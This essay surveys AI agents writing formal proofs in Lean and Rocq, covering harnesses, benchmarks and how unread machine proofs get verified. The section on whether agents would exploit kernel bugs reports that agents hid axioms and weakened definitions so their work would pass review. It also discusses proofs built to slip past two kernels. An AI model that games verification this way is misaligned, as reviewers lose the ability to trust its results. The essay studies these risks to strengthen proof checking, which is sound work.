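RAIN is an agent built for this job. It can search the project for useful lemmas, edit the whole proof and run Rocq, much like the Lean agents described earlier. Its main addition is better feedback when a proof fails. For example, when a proof tries to replace one expression with another, Rocq may report that it found no matching expression. An agent running Rocq from the command line gets this message but not the goal it was trying to prove, so it has to guess whether it used the wrong hypothesis or the right one in the wrong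 direction. RAIN inserts a query just before the failing line, runs Rocq again and gives the model the goal and the available hypotheses.

Rocq also stops at the first error. If a proof has three cases and each contains a mistake, an agent normally finds them one at a time. RAIN temporarily skips the broken case and continues, so the model receives up to three errors at once. Sometimes the errors have a common cause, such as a bad choice of cases, and the model can fix that instead.

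Zhou and colleagues compared RAIN with general coding agents that used the same language models. They ran each agent ten times per theorem. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | RAIN | General coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 36.7% | Claude Code 24.2%, OpenCode 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 89.8% | Claude Code 85.7%, OpenCode 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | Codex 94.7% |

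RAIN helped the weakest model most and didn't help the strongest one at all. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of agent. RAIN mainly saved money. With DeepSeek's model, on the theorems that both agents could prove, an attempt with RAIN cost 1.4 cents on average, about half as much as with Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, it cost 52 cents, compared with 62 for Codex.

When the researchers also switched off both kinds of extra feedback, the success rate fell from 90.9% to 86.8%. With the feedback on, attempts were 26% cheaper and 31% faster. The reduced version still received Rocq's ordinary error messages, so these figures measure only the effect of the extra detail. As in the ShannonProver study, the extra detail mainly saved budget.

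RAIN's lead was larger over older systems with more rigid methods. One, PALM, writes a complete proof and then repairs it with a fixed set of rules, such as replacing a lemma name that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that the whole approach was wrong. Using the same DeepSeek model, PALM proved 61 of 93 theorems in 40 tries each, while RAIN proved 84 in one try each.

The public projects may have been in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on a project that appeared online a month after DeepSeek released its model. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of attempts and Claude Code in 88.4%, so memorized proofs can't explain the high scores.

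#### Longer proofs

Most of the theorems were easy by the standards of the field. People had proved 89 of the 100 in 30 steps or fewer, and RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts on those. Its overall success rate was about 90%, so its rate on the 11 theorems with longer proofs must have been roughly 40 to 50%. It still proved nine of those 11 at least once in ten tries.

Other provers have had more trouble with long proofs. Zhou and colleagues cite a prover for seL4 that chooses one proof step at a time. It proved 77% of theorems on average, but only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. RAIN can rewrite the whole proof at any point, which probably explains some of the difference, although the two systems used different theorems and models.

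RAIN also used most of its tokens on the hard theorems. Its median was 403,000 tokens per theorem, but its mean was 3.05 million, so a few theorems must have taken far more than the rest.

### Short loops inside long projects

On the theorems that both agents could prove, an attempt with DeepSeek's model or GPT-5.4 took 3.5 to 7.5 minutes on average. For a single theorem in a well-organized project, a short loop with good feedback is usually enough. But in RAIN's tests, people had already done the planning. They had written the definitions, stated the theorem and proved the lemmas that came before it, so the agent only had to write the missing proof.

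Anthropic's and Google's agents had to produce whole developments. Anthropic's project took a few weeks, but that doesn't show how long any one agent had to work without help. Most of the work may have consisted of small tasks like RAIN's, because a program is already divided into parts. Suppose a function `parse` reads a file by calling `read_byte` repeatedly. One agent can first prove that `read_byte` never reads past the end of the file. A second agent can then use this fact to prove that `parse` is safe, without looking inside `read_byte`. Ordinary software can list which functions call which others, so the harness can get much of the dependency graph without agents having to build it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had to build their graph from a published argument.

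But the list of calls doesn't show what to prove about each function. Suppose the agent working on `parse` also has to show that its loop stops. It needs to know that every call to `read_byte` moves forward in the file, but the agent working on `read_byte` may have proved only that the call is safe. The proof of `parse` then fails, even if both functions are correct and nobody made a mistake in either proof. The agent has to notice that the missing fact is about `read_byte` and get somebody to prove it. If `read_byte` actually fails to move forward on some inputs, the agent has found a bug.

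RepoProver's agents failed to trace their false lemmas about the Bender–Knuth involution to a wrong definition. Claude evidently did better with the libraries, since it traced hundreds of failures to bugs in the code. This kind of diagnosis requires more autonomy than filling a gap, but not necessarily a long session. An agent that can report exactly which fact is missing can stop there and let the harness start another agent.

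## Checking a proof that nobody has read

Nobody has read all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof or the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Lean's kernel is supposed to make reading them unnecessary, but somebody still has to check that the theorem means what its name suggests and that the kernel accepted a proof of it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard, explains how to check a proof that nobody has read. It came out eight days before the Riemann proof and is mainly about OpenAI's October results. Buzzard considers the Lean code that comes with a paper strong evidence once somebody has answered four questions about it. He disagrees both with people who think such code means the paper must be correct and with people who think bugs in Lean have made it worthless.

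| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and every definition it depends on |
| Does the code compile? | Build all of it from source, in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Run a tool such as comparator or SafeVerify, and list the axioms |
| Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel? | Check it again with independently written kernels |

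### Does the statement match?

Here are two attempts to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard uses almost the same line to show that Lean will compile a false statement. The second statement is equivalent to the theorem that Anthropic's agents proved.

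The mistake in the first line would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, the ones smaller than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd number can be perfect. This file seems to prove that one can:

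```lean
import Mathlib

def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The definition of a perfect number leaves out the word "proper", so it requires *n* to equal the sum of all its divisors, including *n* itself. The only positive number that meets this condition is 1, which is odd. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the theorem looks fine, so a reader has to check the definitions as well to find the error.

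Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Even if the statements match, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any Lean proof of a correctly formalized theorem from translating a text so that every definition and step keeps its meaning. An agent that only has to find a proof can replace a faulty step with a different argument. A successful Lean check then supports the theorem but not the text. The mismatch they found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one example. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler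 conjecture, nevertheless includes the Navier–Stokes result in a list of formalized theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen can both be right, because the mismatch concerns the written argument and his list concerns theorems.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so no automatic translator can translate every text perfectly. But the result covers all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one short statement.

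### Does the code compile?

Buzzard put the Fermat code in a sandbox before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a bigger machine.

By then, Anthropic had already done a recheck of its own. The "proved" mark on Prove2Me was not enough, because the platform had checked each of the 29,511 cards separately, against only the statements of the cards directly below it. To see how this could go wrong, suppose there were two cards like these:

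```lean
-- Card A, which imports card B
theorem A : 1 = 2 := B.symm

-- Card B, which imports card A
theorem B : 2 = 1 := A.symm
```

Here `.symm` turns an equation around. Each proof is valid if the other card is true, so Lean accepts both when it checks them separately. Prove2Me should never mark either card as proved, because it marks a card only after the cards below it have been proved. But trust in the theorem then depends on Prove2Me's bookkeeping as well as on the kernel, and a bug in that bookkeeping could let a circular proof through. An error could also get through if the statement one proof relied on differed slightly from the statement another proof established.

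The morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. An agent had described the plan the night before, in an update that Anthropic later published. The recheck would compare each proof with the statement on its card and allow the proof to assume only Lean's standard axioms and the cards it had declared. It would also confirm that the dependency graph had no cycles and that every chain of dependencies ended.

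The next day, the team built all the cards as a single Lean project. Lean rejects circular imports, and in a single project each card's real proof replaces its `sorry`, so the result no longer depends on Prove2Me. The agent had expected this step to take about a week.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. While the cards were separate, the list for each one would have included the cards below it as unproved assumptions. In the single project, the build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly three axioms, the same ones that Mathlib uses:

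- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection without specifying how.

Any other axiom needs a good reason. Jason Rute, a regular on the Lean community's chat forum, wrote in December 2025 that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute could imagine accepting one that stated an important earlier result too hard to formalize.

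The axiom list wouldn't reveal the problem with the perfect numbers, because that proof uses no unusual axioms. A tool called comparator is designed to catch such mismatches. It takes a "challenge" file, which contains the intended statement, and a "solution" file, which contains the proof. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also specifies which theorems to compare and which axioms to allow. The challenge for perfect numbers could use Mathlib's own definition:

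```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ Nat.Perfect n := by sorry
```

The two theorems have the same name, but one is about `Nat.Perfect` and the other about `IsPerfect`, so comparator would reject the solution. It should also catch a trick that Rute mentions, in which a line earlier in the file gives the theorem contradictory hypotheses, making it easy to prove but worthless. SafeVerify, which DeepMind used to check AlphaProof Nexus's proofs, similarly compares compiled files.

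These tools are recent. In May 2025, Rute was still asking for a checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and entries for cash prizes, and wanted the community to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug. By the end of that year, comparator existed, but Rute considered it a beta at best.

In the Fermat recheck, comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file that imports only Mathlib. It found no extra axioms and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The build also uses the agents' theorem to prove Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so differences in wording between the two don't matter.

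### Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a bug that lets somebody prove 1 = 2 also lets them prove any other statement.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. According to the conjecture, if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The Lean team proposed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

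The disproof had also passed nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug, and the disproof happened to get past both kernels. A fix for nanoda already existed, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and didn't include it.

This weakens the usual argument for using two kernels. If a faulty proof has one chance in a thousand of getting past each kernel, and the kernels' bugs are unrelated, it has one chance in a million of getting past both. But that calculation assumes the proof wasn't designed to get past them. An agent that can test its attempts on both kernels can keep searching for a faulty proof that both accept. Kumar believes the overlap was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

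Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the episode as a reason to doubt the whole approach. To let a second kernel check a proof, Lean has to store it in full, which takes a lot of memory. Isabelle normally doesn't store complete proofs. Its programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

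Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to find several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so nobody had been relying on a false theorem, but they show that a second kernel can help. Storing an untrusted proof also lets people check it without running its author's code.

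#### Kernels with proofs of their own

The better remedy is a kernel that has been proved unable to accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything the kernel accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche could accept a contradiction only if set theory were inconsistent.

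The proof doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the reasoning is circular here too, but a bug in the kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof relied on it.

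Nanoda also accepted every declaration in the Fermat proof. Anthropic had slightly modified Nanoda to make it faster, without changing its rules for checking proofs, and published the changes.

#### A flaw outside the kernel

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long and had check marks beside it in Lean's editor. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the problem to Lean's compiled code, not its kernel. A compiled function for handling text could give a different answer from its logical definition. Because proofs in Lean can rely on the results of compiled code, this mismatch was enough to produce a contradiction.

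The flaw affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34 fixes it. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Anyone who followed the usual procedure would have caught this proof. When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean records the code's answer as an additional axiom, so the proof's list of axioms had four entries instead of three. Comparator would reject the extra axiom unless the user had allowed it. An independent kernel wouldn't necessarily reject the proof, because kernels take axioms as given, so it's important to check the list as well. The Riemann proof was compiled with version 4.33.1, but it depends only on the three standard axioms, so it can't have used the flaw.

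#### Would an agent exploit a bug?

AI models can clearly find bugs in proof assistants. An agent that has promised a proof and can't find one might search for a bug instead, and thousands of agents working for days could try many ideas. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He has seen agents exploit bugs in Lean only when somebody asked them to, although some people have staged demonstrations to make it look otherwise.

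That is reassuring about the agents people have used so far. But the agents in these projects have already hidden axioms and weakened definitions to make their work pass review, and exploiting a kernel bug would be another way to do that. I expect agents to be most likely to cheat on a problem that has no proof, where people would also have the least idea what a real proof should look like.

### How the Lean community certified the Riemann proof

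Alpöge released no written version of the Riemann proof, so the Lean code was the only thing to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities used Buzzard's four questions to certify it.

The statement was already in Mathlib. More than a year before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that formalized it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, other than 1 and the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The formal version excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

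Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks on the day of the release and recorded them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones, since a doctored copy could have changed what the statement meant. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

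To answer the third question, the community wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

For the fourth, several kernels checked the exported proof. This is a plain data file, so malicious code in the Lean files couldn't interfere. Nanoda took 28 minutes, and con-leche checked nearly 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes. The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one of the data types, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised it.

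Claude helped write the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code. This would be a serious weakness if the certification relied on con-leche alone, but it also relies on Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which Claude didn't write. Anyone with a large enough computer can also download the exported proof and repeat the checks.

The size of the proof was a bigger practical problem. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, so a library of a billion lines would need around 3.6 terabytes at the same rate. De Moura says people in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of that size, and that the current way of using external kernels can't handle them. He wants a more compact format and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

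On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. By the following afternoon, mathematicians had much better grounds for believing Alpöge's 17 million lines, which nobody had read, than for believing Masullo's draft, though they still had to work out why the argument in those lines succeeds.

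### When agents write the definitions

A person can work out how much of a formal proof they need to read by starting with the final statement and tracing its definitions back to a trusted library. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and the order of numbers. The Riemann hypothesis also uses complex numbers and the zeta function, which are in Mathlib, and neither statement contains a definition that an agent wrote.

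That is why the definitions agents wrote during the Fermat run couldn't have made the theorem false. If an agent had defined modular forms incorrectly, either the proof would have failed or the wrong definition would have been good enough for the proof. RepoProver's wrong definitions mattered more because the project was supposed to deliver definitions as well as proofs.

The risk is greater when agents write definitions that appear in the final statement. A person who gives a prover a fixed statement has already decided what it should mean. An agent with more autonomy may try several definitions and keep the one that makes the proof work, and a definition that makes the theorem too easy is more likely to be kept than a correct one. This can happen even if the agent isn't dishonest. Human-written statements can also be wrong, as DeepMind found with two of its Erdős problems.

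Some important theorems require definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relied on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is an even better example, because agents have already proved it. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The final statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard says that about 5,600 lines of these definitions determine what the theorem means, and that he hadn't met anyone who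 claimed to have checked them all carefully.

He thinks the agents' success in proving the theorem is the best evidence that the definitions are right. The list includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. If an agent had mistakenly described some other group in place of one of them, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents couldn't have proved it.

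This is a good argument that no groups are missing, but it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. People could guard against this with test lemmas like the ones DeepMind used for integer sequences. For example, they could require a proof that each sporadic entry describes a single group of the known size. A few experts could also manage to read the 5,600 lines, which are about one in every 7,700 lines of the project.

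## Whether the best formal reasoning depends on long-horizon autonomy

The largest formal proofs came from AI systems that ran for days or weeks, but a long run can consist of many short sessions. In this table of the main cases, "unknown" means that a company has withheld the figure or may have published it somewhere less obvious.

| Case | Run time | Typical session | Who chose the subgoals | Tools | Human input |
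|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5, 2025 Putnam | Up to 9 hours | At most 28 tool calls | A separate outlining model | Lean, Mathlib search, Python | Problem statements |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Brascamp–Lieb | Under two weeks, with breaks | Unknown | The agent and two people | Lean, library search, other models | Hints, edits to the plan |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Hours or days | About 20 minutes in one logged case | The agents | Lean, AlphaProof | Lean statements |
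| RepoProver, textbook | One week | 55 turns | The book and the agents | Lean, Mathlib search, a few shell commands | Changes to prompts and priorities |
| FormalFlow, MIP\* = RE theorem | 63 days | Unknown | People set milestones, agents chose lemmas | Lean; others unknown | Milestones, rulings on errors in the paper |
| LeanMarathon, seven theorems | About 12, 12 and 41 hours, excluding waits | Under half an hour | The agents, from the papers | Lean, a restricted editor | Papers and target statements |
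| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Unknown | The agents, from a published exposition | Lean, theorem search, a shared graph | Final statement, occasional priorities |
| Navier–Stokes, finding the argument | 88 hours | Unknown | The agents | Code, a stored copy of the internet | Assigned problems, passed on ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks | Unknown | Alpöge and Claude | Lean; others unknown | Guidance on the mathematics |
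| 123 software libraries | A few weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Rocq; others unknown | Existing tests; the rest unknown |

The sessions of known length are short, but session length is unknown for all four cases at the bottom, which include the most impressive results.

### The case that autonomy is needed

In the Fermat run, the agents wrote about 30,000 intermediate statements themselves and built the theory that Mathlib lacked. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose runs are much shorter, has produced nothing on that scale.

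Single attempts at one theorem can also be very long. Moalla and colleagues report that successful attempts by their simple agent, h1, lasted up to 95 hours and produced up to 7,124 lines of proof. In one of them, the model summarized its work and carried on 1,123 times. On five Erdős problems, continuing an attempt could cost less than starting a new one.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, is the best test of whether agents can build missing theory. It has 341 theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover, taken from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources. Mathematicians wrote and checked the Lean statements. The agent gets the statement, the source's proof and up to $200 of computing, and has to write a Lean proof and any lemmas and definitions it needs.

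| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Solved within the first context | Solved without being told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 200 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 176 | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 79 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 106 | 146 |
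| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Most of the work was building the missing theory. In Astra's 281 solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs depend on is in supporting lemmas and definitions, and 73% of the solutions introduce new definitions. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer models solved that task (a correlation of −0.84). The field of mathematics mattered much less. This pattern fits the researchers' view that building the theory is the main difficulty, though a theorem that needs a lot of new theory may be hard for other reasons too.

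Single attempts failed almost completely. On the 230 tasks with one gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 as an agent but only 6 when it had to answer at once without tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 148 as an agent and 3 in a single attempt. The researchers also kept the agent loop but removed both ways of running Lean. On a sample of 72 tasks, Sol then solved 4, compared with 43 or 44 normally. It could still edit files and revise its work until its budget ran out, so a long run was nearly useless without feedback from Lean.

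These results show that the models need to work in a loop with Lean, but they are weaker evidence that the loop has to be long. Sol's successful runs on the single-gap tasks had a median of 102 turns, about twice as many as an average RepoProver session.

### How much of the persistence comes from the harness

The other two columns of the table show how much the harness contributed. When a model's context was nearly full, the harness had the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary and the files. DeepSeek's model found 101 of its 180 proofs after the first such summary, while Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found all their proofs before the first summary. The strongest model therefore didn't need to carry its work from one context to the next, although a single context can hold a long run.

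Failed runs usually ended because the model gave up, and only 42 of the 1,369 used up their budget. When a model reported failure before using 10% of its budget, the harness automatically replied that it had "not worked hard enough". It sent this message in 835 runs, and 118 of them went on to succeed, including 12 of Astra's 13. An automatic message can therefore supply some of the persistence that people associate with an autonomous agent, but it can't supply ideas. Opus 4.8 received the message in 134 runs and solved none of those tasks.

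AutoformBench is a limited test of long-horizon autonomy. Astra's median solution relied on about 300 lines of new code, and every task had its own workspace, so no agent had to coordinate with others or reuse a definition in a later project. For larger developments, a better test is a harness that deliberately keeps each agent's job small.

### LeanMarathon's four narrow roles

*LeanMarathon* describes such a harness. Its developers tested it on two 2026 papers about Erdős problems, one on when certain infinite sums are irrational and the other on sets in which no number divides another. The harness formalized all seven target theorems in three runs, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Every agent used GPT-5.5 without web access.

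All the shared work is in one Lean file, called the blueprint. Each lemma is stated in Lean and in ordinary mathematical language, with a proof sketch that cites the lemmas it uses. Four types of agent work on this file under fixed rules.

The Blueprinter reads the paper and the target statements, then writes the first version of the file with a placeholder for every proof. It is supposed to divide the argument so that fixing one wrong statement requires as few other changes as possible. The Target-Reviewer then compares the Lean version of each target with the statement people supplied. It can report problems but can't edit anything.

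Each Worker gets one lemma. Before trying to prove it, the Worker checks whether the lemma is stated correctly and, where possible, tests it on numbers or extreme cases. The Worker can add helper lemmas directly before its own, but the editing tool rejects any change to the lemma's Lean statement or to other parts of the file. If the Worker finds a real defect, it files an issue and stops. The Refiner reads these issues together with the paper and repairs the affected part of the blueprint. If a repair breaks a finished proof, the Refiner has to replace the whole proof with a placeholder, which another Worker fills later.

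As in AutoformBot, ordinary software assigns a lemma only after other agents have proved everything it depends on. Every change must pass an automatic check before it enters the main file. Among other things, the check rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because an unused lemma suggests that an agent has strayed from the paper's argument.

The three runs launched 243 Blueprinters, Workers and Refiners, which were active for a total of 109 hours, or about 27 minutes each. The average is slightly lower if the reviewers' sessions are included. Each agent made about 89 tool calls on average. So a project that took 41 hours, even with many Workers running in parallel, was made up of short sessions. At list prices, the computing for the three runs would have cost $257, $189 and $624.

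*FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for formalizing large bodies of literature, has a similar design for a similar reason. Its developers found that an agent typically can't finish a long proof reliably in one uninterrupted run. One agent therefore tries to prove a lemma, another splits the lemma if it is too hard, and a saved graph records the progress between runs.

#### Short sessions still needed a changing plan

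LeanMarathon's agents revised their plan as they worked. In the irrationality paper, a step assumed that *aₙ* is at least *eⁿ* throughout a range, but the range could begin at a point where this is false. A Worker noticed the gap, and the Refiner repaired the argument by weakening an earlier lemma.

The hardest theorem is that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains an infinite chain in which each number divides the next. Its proof takes up about 62 lines of the paper and became roughly 84 entries in the blueprint, 22 of them from the phrase "an induction gives". The Refiner reopened one lemma in ten different rounds, at one point combining several facts in it and later separating them. The system chose subgoals and recovered from its own bad choices for 40 rounds with no human direction. The system as a whole therefore had long-horizon autonomy, even though none of its agents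 worked for very long.

An earlier version of the harness shows how fragile this was. On the irrationality paper, it ran for about twelve days, restarted its blueprint about eight times, and ended with 26 gaps and none of the targets proved. In that version, the Refiner could not see the paper, so it invented machinery that the paper never used. Workers could also declare a lemma impossible just because they expected its proof to exceed a set number of lines, and they often did so. The developers changed both rules, started again, and had a complete proof in about three days.

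*LeanMarathon* concludes that both changes were necessary, but the test made them together, so it can't show that each was needed. It does show that the rules around the agents can determine whether a long project finishes. The most important recovery in this case also came from people, who recognized that the first design had failed and rewrote the rules.

#### The comparison with Aristotle

The developers also gave both papers to Aristotle, Harmonic's commercial prover. It worked on the irrationality paper for 40 hours and wrote 751 lines, but left gaps at the two deepest results. It ran four times over 24 hours on one theorem from the other paper and returned a 24-line file with a placeholder for the proof. LeanMarathon proved that theorem and both of the results Aristotle had left incomplete.

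The difference is striking, but Harmonic doesn't disclose how Aristotle organizes its work, and the two systems use different models. The failure might come from a weaker model, a poor harness or limited compute. Without a test of GPT-5.5 in a plain loop with LeanMarathon's budget, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the four roles.

### Whether the ability sits in the model or the harness

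In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest figures for harnesses. They tested agents on 771 theorems that have no public Lean version. The agents had to write both the statement and the proof, and a result counted as semantically correct only if the Lean theorem meant the same as the original. Claude Code succeeded on 41.9% by itself and 79.8% with AIProver as an add-on. With the same add-on, Codex rose from 34.1% to 62.4%.

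AIProver includes both a harness and a trained model. The researchers repeatedly changed the harness, including its prompts, tool use and stopping rules, and kept a new version if it scored better. In alternate rounds they trained an open-weight model to work inside it, so the gain may not come from the harness alone. Another add-on, Numina-Lean-Agent, raised Claude Code to 72.5%, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on AIProver's particular design.

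AutoformBench suggests the opposite. Arnal and colleagues found that Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in their own plain loop. On most tasks that only Claude Code solved, the plain loop had followed the same mathematical approach but stopped with one or two gaps left. On a theorem about how many times two curves meet, the plain loop stopped after 442 lines, while Claude Code finished in 1,740.

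The results probably disagree because AutoformBench supplies the Lean statements and *AIProver*'s test does not. An agent that has to write the statement itself might prove the wrong theorem, so a harness with good checks can help a great deal. Once people have fixed the statement, Lean already provides the most important check. *AIProver*'s figures are therefore better evidence about how faithfully agents translate mathematics into Lean than about how long they can work autonomously.

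*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that a harness can extend what a cheaper model can do. The system has one agent for statements and another for proofs, and it accepts a split of a theorem only after Lean confirms that the pieces imply the whole. Using DeepSeek's models, it finished three formal proofs in theoretical computer science that OpenAI's October collection had left incomplete, one of which needed about a hundred supporting claims. OpenAI may not have tried very hard to finish them, but the results show that a weaker model could do so with help.

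#### Harnesses that became unnecessary

Liehr and colleagues, who formalize their own research papers, wrote in November 2026 that the special workflows they had needed in February and March were "now largely unnecessary". They recommend a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond itself and Mathlib. This is one group's experience, not a measurement, but other developers have had it too. *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* (2026) describes dropping a five-agent workflow as "over-engineered" and using three agents instead.

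*Numina Fuse* records this change over six months. In early 2026 its developers broke up the work partly because agents couldn't reliably finish long tasks. When better models arrived, they began by removing the parts of the system that existed only to keep tasks short. They didn't measure the effect.

In one measured example, Putnam problem A5, the Numina team had used subagents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a $1,000 budget. Moalla and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in h1's plain loop, and it solved the problem alone for $81.52. But simple loops can also work poorly. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better in h1, which gives a model faster and more convenient access to Lean.

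The parts of a harness that organize a model's work seem to lose value as models improve, while the parts that provide Lean feedback, save progress and check statements have remained useful. Models now supply some of the persistence that the harness had to supply in early 2026, so LeanMarathon shows that a system can work in half-hour sessions but doesn't show whether people will build the next one that way.

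### Human plans as a substitute

Agents may need little autonomy if people write the plan. Two projects led by the mathematician Vasily Ilin divided the work this way, with one person steering the agents and writing no Lean.

Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, describes a new theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles. Under the theorem's conditions, a plasma that no longer changes has a uniform density and temperature, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. The formalization took 10 days and 10,445 lines. Ilin paid $200 for a subscription, but the work would have cost about $6,300 at list prices.

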